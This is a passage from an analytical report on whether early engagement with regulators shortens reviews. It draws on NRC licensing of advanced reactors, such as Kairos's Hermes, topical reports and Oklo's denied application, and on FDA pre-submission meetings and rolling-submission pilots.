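Political support complicates the comparison further. In October 2020 the Department of Energy chose TerraPower and X-energy for a programme to demonstrate advanced reactors. It planned to invest $3.2 billion in the two projects and aimed to have both reactors running within seven years. Tara Neider told the 2022 session that TerraPower "really have no choice" about early engagement because its licensing window was so short. The deadline gave the company a reason to engage early and the government a reason to want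 a quick decision, so if the reviews were quick, either early engagement or political support could be responsible.

### Better evidence that familiarity saves time

The NRC issued the Hermes permit in December 2023, before the ADVANCE Act, the executive order and the new hearing procedure, so none of them can explain its 18-month safety review. The reviews of Kemmerer and Long Mott, both much larger projects, took about as long, with the NRC under more pressure.

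A reactor's size does not predict review time very well. Abilene Christian University in Texas wanted to build a one-megawatt research reactor cooled by molten salt, and its safety review took 21 months. Hermes, also cooled by molten salt, has 35 times the thermal power, but its review took three months less. Kairos's early work may be the reason, but a reactor company also has more staff to answer questions than a university does.

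Comparing Kairos's two reviews avoids that problem. Hermes 2 has broadly the same design as Hermes, but is larger and can generate electricity. The NRC planned to spend 14 months on its safety review and finished in 10, eight months less than it took for Hermes. It used 43 per cent fewer resources than it had estimated, by far the largest saving on the NRC's list, and reused environmental information from the first review. The staff did most of this work before the ADVANCE Act became law in July 2024, so the reforms can explain little of the savings.

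Hermes 2 is good evidence that reviewers work faster on a reactor they know. But they knew this one from a complete formal review, which is far more scrutiny than any developer gets through meetings and topical reports. Early engagement probably could not save much more than those eight months on a reactor of this kind, and a company should expect to save less if reviewers have examined only part of its design in advance.

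The most direct evidence from the NRC comes from factories that make nuclear fuel. In a pilot, staff read draft chapters of applications within a fixed time before filing. Kock and Bowman estimate that this cut the usual schedule and cost by more than 50 per cent, but they do not say how many applications the estimate covers or whether the cost includes the hours that staff spent on the drafts. If it doesn't, some of the saving is work that staff did before filing instead of after.

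Canada offers a comparison where neither the ADVANCE Act nor the executive order applies. The BWRX-300, the reactor that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) wants to build at Clinch River, is already under construction in Ontario. The Canadian and US regulators formed a joint group to assess the design in 2022. Beth Vary of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission said that the commission's assessment for the Ontario plant took 26 months instead of the usual 32, and she credited the collaboration. That is a cut of 19 per cent, but it is a single case, and the explanation comes from an official whose agency took part. The case also concerns regulators sharing work rather than a developer engaging with a regulator early.

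The Clinch River review started with many advantages. NRC staff could use the Canadian findings. The BWRX-300 is water-cooled and descends from the ESBWR, which the NRC had already approved, so GE Hitachi's topical reports dealt mainly with the differences between the two. TVA had applied for a permit for the site in 2016 and received it in 2019. Kock and Bowman mention that staff had worked with Native American tribes on earlier reviews in the area, and that this probably helped them finish an environmental assessment for preliminary work at the site nearly three months early. With these advantages, the staff completed the safety review in about 11 months. However, much of their familiarity with the project came from earlier formal NRC decisions, which had also taken years.

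### Oklo's denial

The NRC's list of planned and actual review times includes approvals and reviews in progress but no denials, so it omits Oklo's application. Oklo, a California company, began talking to the NRC in 2016 about Aurora, a small reactor that uses fast neutrons and metal fuel. In March 2020 it applied for a combined licence to build and operate one in Idaho. The NRC accepted the application for review that June and denied it about 19 months later, in January 2022, because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents or which equipment mattered most to safety. According to the GAO, the NRC partly blamed the denial on limited and ineffective early engagement.

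Oklo was in contact with the NRC for more than three years before filing, about as long as Kairos, so the length of engagement alone doesn't explain why their reviews differed. The issues they settled in that time matter more. Kairos used it to seek formal approval of its most unusual features. Oklo's application failed on two subjects that the 2021 white paper lists among those a developer should settle through topical reports, but the NRC staff published the paper more than a year after Oklo filed. A readiness assessment is also meant to catch such gaps.

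The denial left Oklo free to apply again, and the company went back to pre-application engagement. It has also sought authorisation through the Department of Energy's own reactor pilot programme. Oklo broke ground at Idaho National Laboratory in September 2025, and in June 2026 the department approved its preliminary safety analysis for an Aurora there. According to World Nuclear News' *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor* (2026), the company was still seeking an NRC licence for later commercial plants, ten years after its first contact with the NRC.

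The two routes may merge. In 2026 the NRC proposed a faster review for designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already authorised and tested, according to Mondaq's *The NRC Seeks Public Comment by May 18 on Interim Guidance* (2026). For a company like Oklo, the early review would then come from another agency, which is also trying to get new reactors built. NRC staff would have to decide how far to trust that agency's findings.

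### A comparison that would separate the causes

Comparing whole applications is unlikely to show whether early engagement shortened reviews. There are only a handful of applications, nearly every developer now engages early, and the law, the deadlines and the hearing procedure all changed within about a year.

Comparing sections of the same application would work better. In every application, the staff examined some sections before filing and first saw others at filing, but all the sections share the same applicant, political pressure and deadline. For each section, the NRC could count the staff hours, the requests for further information and the weeks until the draft safety evaluation was ready. Ending the count at the draft would exclude the final management and advisory reviews, where the recent reforms have had most of their effect. The agency bills developers for staff time both before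 and after filing, so it should already have many of the records.

One bias would remain because developers tend to choose their hardest subjects for early review, as Kairos did. Those sections might still take longer after filing even if the early work had helped a great deal. The NRC could correct for this by comparing reviews of the same subject across companies, before and after the 2025 order. For example, it could compare reviews of fuel testing at a company that had an approved topical report and at one that did not.

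New applications will make this easier. Blue Energy, another developer, submitted the first part of an application for a BWRX-300 in Texas in September 2026, and X-energy plans more of its reactors in Washington state. The NRC would be reviewing designs it has just examined, under roughly the same rules. TerraPower offers a different test, because it intends to apply for Kemmerer's operating licence by March 2028 and sent the NRC an engagement plan for it in October 2025. That review should also benefit if the construction permit review was quick because the staff understood the reactor, but if they, instead, left hard questions for later, they will have to resolve them then.

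## Topical reports: approving parts of a reactor design in advance

Kairos and TerraPower did much of their early work with the NRC through topical reports. Once a company files its application, an approved report saves work only if the staff could judge the report's subject separately from the rest of the reactor.

### From submission to approval

The NRC's *Topical Report Process* (2022), a set of instructions for staff, describes the review. Most companies first meet the staff to outline the report and get preliminary comments. After the company submits the report, managers estimate the hours needed and assign reviewers, who check whether it is complete enough to examine. The staff will not review conceptual or unfinished material. This check can take 60 days for a complex report. The staff then accept the report, ask the company to supplement it or turn it down.

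The staff start the detailed review by drafting as much of the safety evaluation as they can. They leave "holes" where they lack information and turn these into written questions for the company. They may also audit the company's calculations and supporting records. The company must formally submit anything from the audit that the staff want to rely on.

After the staff use the answers to complete the draft, the NRC's lawyers may check it, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards may review it. The company sees the draft only so that it can point out trade secrets. After the staff issue the final evaluation, the company republishes its report with the evaluation included and adds "-A", for "accepted", to the title. Once the staff confirm that the technical content has not changed, applicants can cite the report.

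The evaluation also sets limitations and conditions. A limitation restricts where the report applies. For example, a company's model may work at any pressure, but the approval may cover only a certain range. A condition is something else an applicant must do or supply to use the report, such as providing data showing that its own plant meets the criteria. Some limitations and conditions begin as questions the company could not answer. The staff can suspend or close a review over such a question, but they can also approve the report and leave the question to a later application. A long list of conditions may therefore mean that much of the review is still to come.

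### Smaller and larger alternatives

A white paper avoids nearly all of these steps, but the NRC responds only with comments. It treats technical reports submitted before an application in much the same way, even if they contain detailed test data. A developer that wants a finding on its data has to submit a topical report or wait for the formal review. White papers are more useful for questions that come up before there is finished work to examine.

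Developers can also seek an early site permit, which settles whether a place is suitable for a reactor before they commit to building there, or a standard design approval, which covers a whole reactor design or a major part of one. A standard design approval is hardly more final than a topical report. According to the NRC's roadmap for new reactor types, quoted by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2019), the approval records the staff's conclusive findings, but the agency can reconsider the same issues later. It can do so when it certifies the design by regulation, or at a hearing on an application to build the reactor. An early site permit is more final because the NRC issues it after a public hearing.

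### Kairos's fuel qualification report

Hermes, Kairos's test reactor, will use carbon fuel pebbles cooled by molten fluoride salt. Each pebble contains many tiny particles, each with a uranium core surrounded by layers of carbon and silicon carbide. These layers are the main barrier to the release of radioactive material, so Kairos has to show that very few particles will fail. In June 2020 it submitted a topical report, KP-TR-011, on how it would show this for Hermes and for larger power reactors.

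The review took 32 months, according to the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation for Topical Report "Fuel Qualification Methodology"* (2023). The next table compares its dates with those of the Hermes application, which come from the NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2023) and list of project milestones.

| Date | Fuel qualification report | Hermes application |
|---|---|---|
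| 30 June 2020 | Kairos submits the report | |
| 20 November 2020 | Staff send questions | |
| 4 August 2021 | Staff send more questions | |
| 29 September 2021 | | Kairos files the safety part of the application |
| October 2021 to June 2022 | Six closed meetings to clarify answers | Formal review begins (late November 2021) |
| April and July 2022 | Kairos submits two revised versions | |
| 20 December 2022 | Advisory committee asks for changes | |
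| 2 March 2023 | Staff issue the final evaluation | |
| 13 June 2023 | | Staff issue the safety evaluation |

One of the main questions was whether Kairos could rely on tests of other fuel. The Department of Energy had already irradiated similar particles at Idaho National Laboratory, and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, had described the results in its own topical report. The staff found Kairos's particles similar enough for those results to apply within the range of conditions tested. The planned power reactor would exceed that range on every measure except average temperature, so Kairos had proposed limiting its reactors to the tested range until it had more data.

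The staff also had to decide whether Kairos's planned tests would show that the pebbles were strong enough. Kairos proposed to crush them between steel plates, drop them or fire them at a hard target, and measure how they wear and how far salt gets into them. It would run the strength tests on fresh pebbles at room temperature. The staff agreed that this was the harsher case, because published research showed that heat and irradiation both make the material stronger.

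Chemistry was harder to settle because iron, chromium and nickel from a reactor's steel can dissolve in the salt and attack silicon carbide. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the draft evaluation in a letter, *Safety Evaluation of the Kairos Topical Report KP-TR-011, Revision 2* (2022), and warned that the bed of pebbles might act as a filter and collect these metals. The committee was even more concerned that Kairos did not plan to irradiate finished pebbles from its production line before Hermes started. Manufacturing can leave partial cracks that the standard quality test misses and that could grow under irradiation. German and Chinese developers had irradiated their own pebbles in test reactors.

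The committee recommended treating Hermes as a prototype and using results from its operation to answer both concerns, rather than asking the NRC to delay the reactor until Kairos had done these tests. The law allows a lighter burden of proof for test reactors than for power reactors, and the committee wanted the staff to say openly how much they were relying on that lighter burden.

The draft contained one condition, according to the committee's letter, and the final evaluation has two. The original condition requires applicants for test reactors to justify using the method for rapid changes in power. Kairos had already accepted the same requirement for its commercial reactors. The new condition requires anyone applying to operate a commercial reactor to show that impurities in the salt will cause no significant particle failures. The evidence must include tests of representative pebbles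 irradiated in salt, and these pebbles can come from Hermes.

For Hermes itself, the staff decided that further pebble tests were unnecessary. Their reasons included Kairos's plans to control the salt's chemistry, inspect pebbles as they circulate and watch for signs of failed particles.

Kairos thus got its method for qualifying its fuel approved before it had finished qualifying the fuel. The staff made no finding on the formulas Kairos would derive from its tests, or on its use of KP-BISON, the computer program that predicts how particles behave. Kairos has since said it checked the program against the Idaho data.

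The Hermes application cited eight of Kairos's 11 topical reports, including this one. The NRC staff confirmed that the conditions on all eight "were satisfied or could be reasonably left to the operating license application". But the NRC approved the fuel report 17 months after Kairos filed the application, only about three months before the staff finished their safety evaluation, so Kairos could not have relied on the approval when it applied. More than half of the fuel review took place after filing. The review may still have helped, because specialists had already been studying the fuel for 15 months when the application arrived.

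### Review times and recent changes

The NRC has four review tracks for topical reports. A new report on a complex subject can take up to two years, and a simpler one should take no more than a year. A minor revision takes six to 12 months. If an existing safety evaluation covers the subject, staff can confirm that in three to six months. Kairos's fuel report took eight months longer than the nominal two years.

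In May 2025 the NRC set an 18-month schedule for reviewing topical reports, counted from acceptance to the final safety evaluation. A footnote on the NRC's page of schedules limits this schedule to reports from companies that already hold a licence or have an application under review. Reports from reactor vendors and from developers that have not yet applied, which include most of the reports discussed here, have no target. If an application cites a report that the NRC is still reviewing, the application's own 18-month schedule covers that report too. A developer worried about slow reviews therefore has some reason to submit a report with its application instead of before it, which would defeat the purpose of early approval.

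Since October 2025 the NRC has charged advanced reactor developers $148 an hour instead of $318 for some of its work, including pre-application work. It has also told the advisory committee to concentrate on novel and noteworthy issues, which should shorten reviews of routine topical reports. A fuel as unusual as Kairos's would presumably still go to the committee.

### What approval in parts can miss

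Reviewers who study one part at a time may overlook how the parts affect each other. The committee found this problem even within a single report, the one on fuel. Kairos planned to irradiate pebbles without salt and to test them in salt without radiation, so neither set of tests would show how radiation and salt together affect the pebbles. The plan could therefore miss a cause of failure even if each test was sound.

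The problem also arises between reports. Kairos submitted separate reports on how its fuel would perform, how it would qualify the fuel, and how much radioactive material an accident could release. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called the three subjects "highly interrelated" in its letter on the first report, *Safety Evaluation of the Kairos Topical Report, KP-TR-010, Revision 3* (2021), but had not yet been able to review the other two. NRC staff could not make findings in several areas because Kairos had left items open and had not finished checking its methods. The committee still recommended approval because the conditions covered these gaps, but it asked for a road map showing how the reports fitted together and in what order they would arrive.

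A design may also fall outside the conditions of a report it depends on. The committee noted that the power per particle in Kairos's design was higher than the Electric Power Research Institute's report covered, although most other operating conditions were well within the report's limits. A company can then change the design, produce more evidence or ask the staff to examine the difference. The last two take some of the time the approval was supposed to save.

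Finally, a company may change its plans after it has asked for approval. In November 2020, the NRC approved Kairos's method for choosing the accidents its reactors must withstand, 15 months after the company submitted it, according to the approval letter in Kairos Power's *KP-FHR Risk-Informed Performance-Based Licensing Basis Development Methodology*. But Kairos had decided to license a test reactor, Hermes, first. The Hermes application did not cite the method, so the work did not help with the company's first application, though Kairos may use it later for a power reactor. The same decision led Kairos to widen another report, on which regulations apply to its reactors, while the NRC was reviewing it. That report went through three more revisions.

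The NRC answers these worries by saying that approving a topical report does not approve any particular plant. An applicant that cites a report must show that its plant meets the report's conditions, and NRC staff check this every time. The NRC's *General Information on Topical Reports* calls the check "an essential step". The check should catch a reactor that runs hotter than the report allows, or a required test that nobody has done.

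However, the check can miss anything that the list of conditions leaves out. The staff's draft lacked the condition about salt impurities, which appeared only after the committee's letter. Without it, Kairos could have applied to operate a power reactor and met every listed condition without testing irradiated fuel in salt. Staff reviewing the whole reactor might have noticed the gap, but the approval would have given them a reason not to look. Hermes also shows that an applicant can get a construction permit without meeting every condition, so the plant may already be built if the applicant fails one at the operating licence stage.

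### Reopening an approval

An unmet condition or a significant design change can reopen an approval, and a challenge at a licensing hearing may too. The company can also reopen the subject by revising the report, which then goes through the same procedure again, or a faster one if the revision is small. The company can withdraw an obsolete report, and the NRC's *Topical Report Submittal Procedure* says that applicants can no longer cite a withdrawn report.

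New evidence can matter even if the design stays the same. NRC regulations require the safety analysis for an operating licence to cover relevant information that has emerged since the preliminary analysis for the construction permit. If pebbles from Hermes were found to contain damaged particles, Kairos would have to address the damage in its applications for power reactors, whatever the staff had concluded in 2023.

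### Which topics suit early approval

Under the NRC's three criteria, a topical report should cover a subject that staff can evaluate independently of a particular application, produce a result that several applications can use, and make reviewing those applications more efficient. Together with the refusal to review unfinished work, these criteria suggest that part of a reactor design, or of an AI safety case, is suitable for early approval if it has a clear boundary, its inputs are stable, and later applications can reuse the result.

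The Electric Power Research Institute's report does well on all three. It covers one kind of fuel particle under a stated range of conditions, its irradiation tests are complete, and any company that uses similar particles can cite it. Kairos's pebble report has a less clear boundary, because the pebbles' behaviour depends on the salt and on the steel that the salt touches. Many of its inputs also did not exist yet. It was therefore sensible to approve the test plan and leave the results for later, since a plan can be stable before its results are known.

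The fuel performance report was a weaker candidate because it depended on a program that the staff had not reviewed and on two other reports that the committee had not seen. When subjects depend on each other this closely, reviewers need to see them together, or at least know what each one assumes about the others.

Reuse matters because a topical report can take as long to review as an entire reactor now does. The NRC makes exceptions to the reuse criterion, for example when a report would help resolve a safety problem or save the industry a lot of money. But a company that plans only one reactor and is still changing its design is usually better off with a white paper, which costs far less to redo.

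## Meetings with the FDA before submission and their effect on approval

The FDA decides many more applications than the NRC, so companies that met with the agency can be compared with companies that did not, which reactor reviews do not allow. Consultants hired by the FDA have made this comparison for meetings at each stage of a medicine's development.

### The meetings in order

A medicine usually goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a few people, phase 2 looks for the right dose and signs of benefit, and phase 3 tests the medicine in larger groups and supplies most of the evidence for approval. Three meetings with the FDA are timed around these phases.

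The first, the pre-IND meeting, comes before the company asks to begin human trials. It covers topics such as animal studies, manufacturing and the plan for the first trial. A company that has chosen a specific product to develop and has an unusual problem can ask for help even earlier, at an INTERACT meeting.

The end-of-phase-2 meeting matters most for the final evidence. The company and the FDA discuss how many phase 3 trials to run, whom to enrol and what to measure as the main result (the primary endpoint).

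The pre-submission meeting takes place after the last trials. The company presents its headline results and agrees with the FDA on what a complete application will contain. The company should hold this meeting at least two months before it applies, so that it has time to act on the FDA's comments.

The timetable comes from the FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, the commitments that accompany the fees companies pay to help fund reviews.

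| Meeting | Target for holding it, after the request | Company's documents due | FDA's preliminary answers due |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACT | 75 days | with the request | 5 days before |
| Pre-IND | 60 days | 30 days before | 2 days before |
| End of phase 2 | 70 days | 50 days before | 5 days before |
| Pre-submission | 60 days | 30 days before | 2 days before |

A company has to send the FDA specific questions, which the agency answers in writing before the meeting. Some companies then cancel the meeting because the written answers are enough. After a meeting, the FDA has 30 days to issue minutes listing agreements, disagreements and unresolved issues, and the company can ask the agency to clarify them.

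The FDA does not always keep to its timetable for this kind of work. According to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, the agency met all ten of its goals for reviewing applications submitted in fiscal year 2024, but only 25 of 32 procedural goals, a group that includes those for meetings. (Its fiscal years begin in October.)

Under the FDA's commitments, companies should treat what they hear at these meetings "only as recommendations" unless the agency cites a legal requirement. A company that wants a firmer agreement can request a special protocol assessment by submitting its plan for a phase 3 trial with specific questions. The FDA replies within 45 days. If they agree on the trial's design and analysis, the FDA will not change its position later unless a public health concern emerges that nobody had recognised at the time. The company must already have had an end-of-phase-2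 meeting, so that FDA staff know how the trial fits into the rest of the development programme.

This agreement resembles an approved topical report on a test plan, such as the one Kairos obtained for its fuel. The FDA commits to the method, but the company still needs a good result.

Makers of medical devices ask for advice mainly through a Pre-Submission, part of the FDA's Q-Submission programme. The company describes the device and its planned tests, and asks specific questions. The FDA aims to send written feedback within 70 days, and the company can also request a meeting. The agency will discuss whether a planned study is suitable, but it will not review the data in advance to say whether they justify approval. Its feedback does not bind its later decision. The evaluations described below cover only medicines, so they cannot show whether Pre-Submissions shorten device reviews.

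### What a second review costs

The evaluations mostly measure first-cycle approval, meaning approval in the first round of FDA review. This is a reasonable stand-in for time because a second round can easily add more than a year. Eastern Research Group's *Assessment of the Program for Enhanced Review Transparency and Communication* (2016) covered applications from fiscal years 2008 to 2012. When the FDA turned down an application on the standard timetable and the company tried again, the median wait before resubmission was 10.4 months. The FDA then allows itself two or six months for the second review, depending on how much of the resubmission is new.

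Some medicines should fail, and the measure misses the benefit of meetings that persuade companies to abandon them. Such a meeting may save a company several years of work on a hopeless drug, but the evaluations count only medicines whose makers applied for FDA approval.

### Two studies with opposite results

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton did the first study for the FDA, *Independent Evaluation of FDA's First Cycle Review Performance* (2006), which used the agency's own files on 77 applications for new medicines from fiscal years 2002 to 2004. Of the products with an end-of-phase-2 meeting, 52 per cent won approval in the first review cycle, compared with 29 per cent of those without one. For the pre-submission meeting, the figures were 47 and 33 per cent. The firm concluded that the end-of-phase-2 meeting helped, which agreed with what FDA staff had told it in interviews.

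Booz Allen's follow-up, *Independent Evaluation of FDA's First Cycle Review Performance* (2008), added 85 applications from fiscal years 2005 to 2007 and found the reverse. Among the added applications, 44 per cent of products with an end-of-phase-2 meeting won first-cycle approval, compared with 79 per cent of products without one. The firm in effect called this "perhaps surprising", but did not explain it.

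The follow-up also covers a larger set of 100 applications from the earlier years, including some the FDA decided too late for the first study. Its charts give enough detail to calculate approval rates for that set, and for companies with and without a previous FDA approval.

| Applications | First-cycle approval with an end-of-phase-2 meeting | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–04, first study | 24 of 46 (52%) | 6 of 21 (29%) |
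| 2002–04, larger set | 29 of 58 (50%) | 20 of 42 (48%) |
| 2005–07 | 29 of 66 (44%) | 15 of 19 (79%) |
| 2002–07, companies with a previous approval | 48 of 94 (51%) | 24 of 36 (67%) |
| 2002–07, companies without one | 10 of 30 (33%) | 11 of 25 (44%) |

The advantage that the first study found almost disappears in the larger set. The first study may also have misclassified some products as having had no meeting, because it relied on files that often left out events before submission.

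Neither evaluation tested whether its result could be due to chance, because the numbers were small. The counts in the table can be checked with Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. If meetings made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as the first study's about one time in nine, and a gap as large as the one in 2005–07 about one time in a hundred. The unfavourable 2005–07 result is therefore harder to attribute to chance.

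This still doesn't show that meetings do harm, because a company may skip the end-of-phase-2 meeting when its drug is doing unusually well. For some drugs for serious diseases, the FDA holds the equivalent meeting after phase 1, and a few of these drugs are approved without a conventional phase 3 trial. Such drugs would have no end-of-phase-2 meeting and a better than average chance of quick approval.

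### Finding problems and fixing them

In the first study, Booz Allen Hamilton found that 71 per cent of applications with a major problem that the FDA had raised before submission still had that problem when the agency made its first decision. Problems with safety and effectiveness were the least likely to be solved, presumably because solving them often takes another trial.

The firm suggested several reasons. The FDA may not have made clear how serious the problem was, or the company may have disagreed or thought it could settle the matter during the review. Some companies may have preferred to apply anyway and accept a first-round rejection, partly to get a thorough review and a full list of objections they could deal with all at once.

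Others avoided the problem. One company had planned to offer its drug as a first treatment, but the FDA doubted that it was as good as existing therapies. So the company applied to sell it for patients whose first treatment had not worked, and won first-cycle approval.

The meetings also left some problems undiscussed. FDA staff told the firm that pre-submission meetings were largely administrative and concentrated on the format of the application. One meeting did not cover a high rate of tumours in animal studies, although the company probably had the results by then. Another did not cover an unsuitable primary endpoint, which should have been caught much earlier, at the end-of-phase-2 meeting.

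The 2008 evaluation compared problems by when the FDA found them:

- Of 43 applications with a major problem identified before submission, 17 (40 per cent) won first-cycle approval.
- Of 16 whose major problems emerged only during the review, 3 (19 per cent) did.
- Of 26 with no major problem on record before the decision, 24 (92 per cent) did.

Companies seem to do better when they hear about a problem early, although 16 is a small group and the late problems may have been harder ones. The gap between the first two groups is much smaller than the gap between either of them and the third, so whether a medicine has a serious problem matters far more than when the regulator points it out.

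The same evaluation found that 71 per cent of companies that applied within six months of their pre-submission meeting won first-cycle approval, compared with 39 per cent of those that waited longer. The earlier applications had shown no benefit from applying promptly, and the firm thought the meetings might have improved because the FDA had begun to discuss data as well as format. But a company that learns of a serious problem at the meeting has a good reason to delay its application, so the problem may explain both the delay and the lower approval rate.

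Familiarity gained before submission may be lost if FDA staff change before the formal review. When the FDA's medical team leader stayed the same from the pre-submission period through the review, 56 per cent of applications won first-cycle approval, against 38 per cent when the leader changed. Changes of project manager or senior management made no clear difference. The firm had records on the team leader for only 73 applications, and it concluded that staff turnover in general had not affected approval.

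### Which companies meet the FDA

The selection problem raised earlier would make meetings look more useful than they are, because better-prepared companies are more likely to engage. But companies with difficult drugs also have more to discuss, which would make meetings look useless or harmful.

Booz Allen's figures suggest that both company experience and the difficulty of the drug affected the results. Just over a quarter of experienced companies had no end-of-phase-2 meeting, compared with about half of newcomers, and experienced companies had a first-cycle approval rate of 55 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for newcomers. Experience should therefore have made the meetings look more effective than they were. Yet within each group, companies that held the meeting had a lower approval rate than those that didn't. Some other difference must have outweighed experience, most plausibly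 the difficulty of the drug.

Approval also varies with the priority the FDA gives a medicine. It gives priority review, with a shorter deadline, to medicines that promise a major advance or treat a condition with no adequate therapy. In fiscal years 2002 to 2007, these had a first-cycle approval rate of 67 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the rest. The firm checked whether priority status changed its other results, but published no breakdown for the end-of-phase-2 meeting. It also left the scientific merit of the applications out of the study, so nobody can tell whether a company failed despite good advice or because the drug did not work.

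The EMA's figures, mentioned earlier, cover companies that complied with its scientific advice, not all those that received it. This makes them a better test of whether advice helps, since advice can hardly improve a trial if the company ignores it. The figures understate the gap between companies that complied and those that didn't, because the EMA compared the compliant companies with all developers, including the compliant ones.

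But companies choose whether to follow the FDA's advice, and one that rejects an endpoint because it would expose a weakness in the drug might not have won approval even if it had accepted it. To separate the effect of the advice from the effect of that choice, a study would need to compare companies that received similar advice about similar drugs and record why some did not follow it.

### The Program of 2012

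In October 2012 the FDA introduced a new review process, called "the Program", for medicines with new active ingredients and new biological products, such as vaccines and antibodies. Staff now had to update the company halfway through the review and meet it again near the end. The review clock now started 60 days after the application arrived, once the FDA had accepted it, which gave both sides two more months.

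Eastern Research Group, a consulting firm, compared 171 applications under the Program with 219 from the five years before it. The share approved in the first cycle rose from 54.8 to 79.5 per cent. The increase was large for both priority medicines (71.8 to 90.1 per cent) and standard ones (45.4 to 70.0 per cent), and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the rate had been rising for years before the Program began:

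| Fiscal year of application | First-cycle approval rate |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 40.0% |
| 2009 | 43.4% |
| 2010 | 58.6% |
| 2011 | 64.1% |
| 2012 | 72.9% |
| 2013 (first year of the Program) | 71.4% |
| 2014 | 86.0% |
| 2015 | 79.6% |

Most of the improvement came before the change, and the rate dipped slightly in the Program's first year. The average for the earlier period is low mainly because of 2008 and 2009.

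The Program is also weak evidence about early engagement, because its main additions came after the company had applied. Pre-submission meetings were already routine. Companies had held one before 142 of the 171 applications, and for another 19, the FDA had agreed to a meeting that was later cancelled, often because the FDA's written comments were enough. Eastern Research Group could not test whether the meetings improved outcomes, because so few applications lacked one.

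The firm did find that 87.7 per cent of applications won first-cycle approval when the meeting participants had summed up what they had agreed, compared with 71.9 per cent when they had not. It doubted that the summaries caused the difference and thought they probably reflected good communication in general.

The Program illustrates that a longer formal review can shorten the total time to approval. The median time from receipt to first-cycle approval rose from 10 months to 12 for standard applications, and from 6 to 7.9 for priority ones. Companies and reviewers said the extra weeks sometimes let them settle a problem that would otherwise have forced a second round of review.

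If a failed standard application takes another 10.4 months to prepare and six to review, a second round adds about 16 months. By this rough calculation, adding two months to every review saves time on average only if it spares at least one application in eight a second round, which means raising first-cycle approvals by about 12 percentage points. Under the Program, first-cycle approvals of standard applications were nearly 25 points higher than in the whole earlier period, well above that threshold. But they were less than six points higher than in 2012 alone, when 64.5 per cent succeeded, and an increase that small would not make up for the longer reviews.

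Nearly all the reviewers interviewed said that preparing for the new meetings added to their workload, although the FDA had expected the Program to need no additional resources. Most found the extra work manageable, but some warned that any further duties might lead to missed deadlines or less thorough reviews.

First-cycle approval rates have since remained well above those of the early 2000s. The FDA's latest report gives preliminary rates of 76 per cent for priority applications and 68 per cent for standard ones filed in fiscal year 2024. These rates are lower than the Program's averages, but they appear to cover all new drug applications, including those for new versions of existing medicines, so they are not evidence that the Program's results have worsened.

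## Rolling submission and real-time review of medicines

At a pre-application meeting, the FDA sees a company's plans and a summary of its data. With rolling submission, the agency receives parts of the application itself, sometimes months before the rest. The FDA allows this for medicines with Fast Track status, which it gives to products that may fill an unmet need in treating a serious disease.

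The FDA does not have to read these parts early. According to FDA's *Continuous Marketing Applications* (2003), staff do so as resources allow, and only after the company has paid any application fee. A company could therefore submit its animal studies and not know months later whether anyone had started reviewing them. When Congress renewed the law on review fees in 2002, the agency agreed to test whether a firmer commitment to early review would work better.

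### Pilot 1: a deadline for early sections

From October 2003, the FDA's Pilot 1 let companies with Fast Track medicines submit up to four sections of an application early, up to about a year before the complete application. Each section had to be roughly as complete as in a finished application, and if it covered manufacturing, the factory had to be ready for inspection. The FDA promised to review each section within six months of receipt and to send the company a letter listing any problems. It set no deadline for reading the company's reply.

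The FDA accepted 11 products. One company withdrew soon after sending its first section because its drug did not work. For the other ten, staff kept their six-month promise. The FDA hired an independent consultant for the evaluation mentioned earlier. The full report, *CMA Pilot 1 Evaluation and Pilot 2 Preliminary Evaluation Studies* (2006), compared these ten with eight Fast Track products outside the pilot whose makers had also sent parts early, and with a larger group of new medicines that had priority review.

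| Group | First-cycle approvals | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot 1 | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Other Fast Track products with rolling submission | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| New medicines with priority review, fiscal years 2002–04 | 16 of 26 | 62% |

The gap between the pilot and the other Fast Track products means little because there were so few products. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than 60% of the time. The comparison also measures the effect of promising early review more than the effect of doing it, because the FDA reviewed early parts of the applications for at least three of the eight other products. For the remaining five, the FDA first requested information only after the whole application had arrived, so it is unclear whether staff had started reviewing sooner.

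The evaluators found that only one product clearly benefited. Its maker sent the manufacturing section four months ahead and had time to fix the problems the FDA found. Two other products had serious manufacturing problems, but their makers had sent that section last. One of these products needed a three-month extension. The other four approved products had only minor problems, would have received close attention anyway because they met such a serious need, or gained only a little extra warning.

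All three products that failed in the first cycle lacked convincing evidence that they worked. One had not been shown to be about as good as an existing treatment, one had been tested in an unsuitable group of patients, and one had missed its clinically meaningful endpoints. Fixing such problems requires a new trial, so a few months' warning helps little.

Timing was part of the problem, because only one company sent a section more than six months before its complete application. The FDA had six months to send its letter about each section, so if a company sent a section four months early, the letter was due two months after the complete application arrived. In a six-month priority review, that left the company four months to respond before the FDA's decision, or just one month if it had sent the section one month early.

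The evaluators estimated 190 to 360 extra FDA staff hours per application, or roughly five to nine reviewer-weeks, assuming that every possible extra task was necessary. In the breakdown in FDA's *CMA Final Report Part III*, nearly all of these hours went to meetings, letters, negotiations and setting up the pilot, and only 12 went to repeated review. Staff had to repeat work on just one product, whose first section had arrived 13 months before the complete application. In the model given earlier, d was small and overhead was large, but d might have been larger if more companies had used the full year.

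The evaluation found no conclusive reason to continue the pilot or to end it. It suggested adding the pilot's better features (complete sections and a firm deadline) to the ordinary Fast Track programme, provided the FDA got more staff to do the work.

### Why the trial results came last

FDA staff and companies told the evaluators that the clinical section, which reports the human trials, is usually the last to be ready. It also depends most on the other sections. The label, for example, has to combine findings from every discipline. A company that sent clinical results early might have to update them later, and the update could extend the FDA's deadline.

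Manufacturing was the easiest section to review separately, and reviewing it early could let inspectors visit distant factories sooner. But most companies said they could finish it only three to six months before the rest of the application, because it takes time to show that a product stays stable in storage. If they made batches for sale too early, some of the shelf life would be gone before approval. Finishing early was even harder for biological products because they need more test batches and often have shorter shelf lives.

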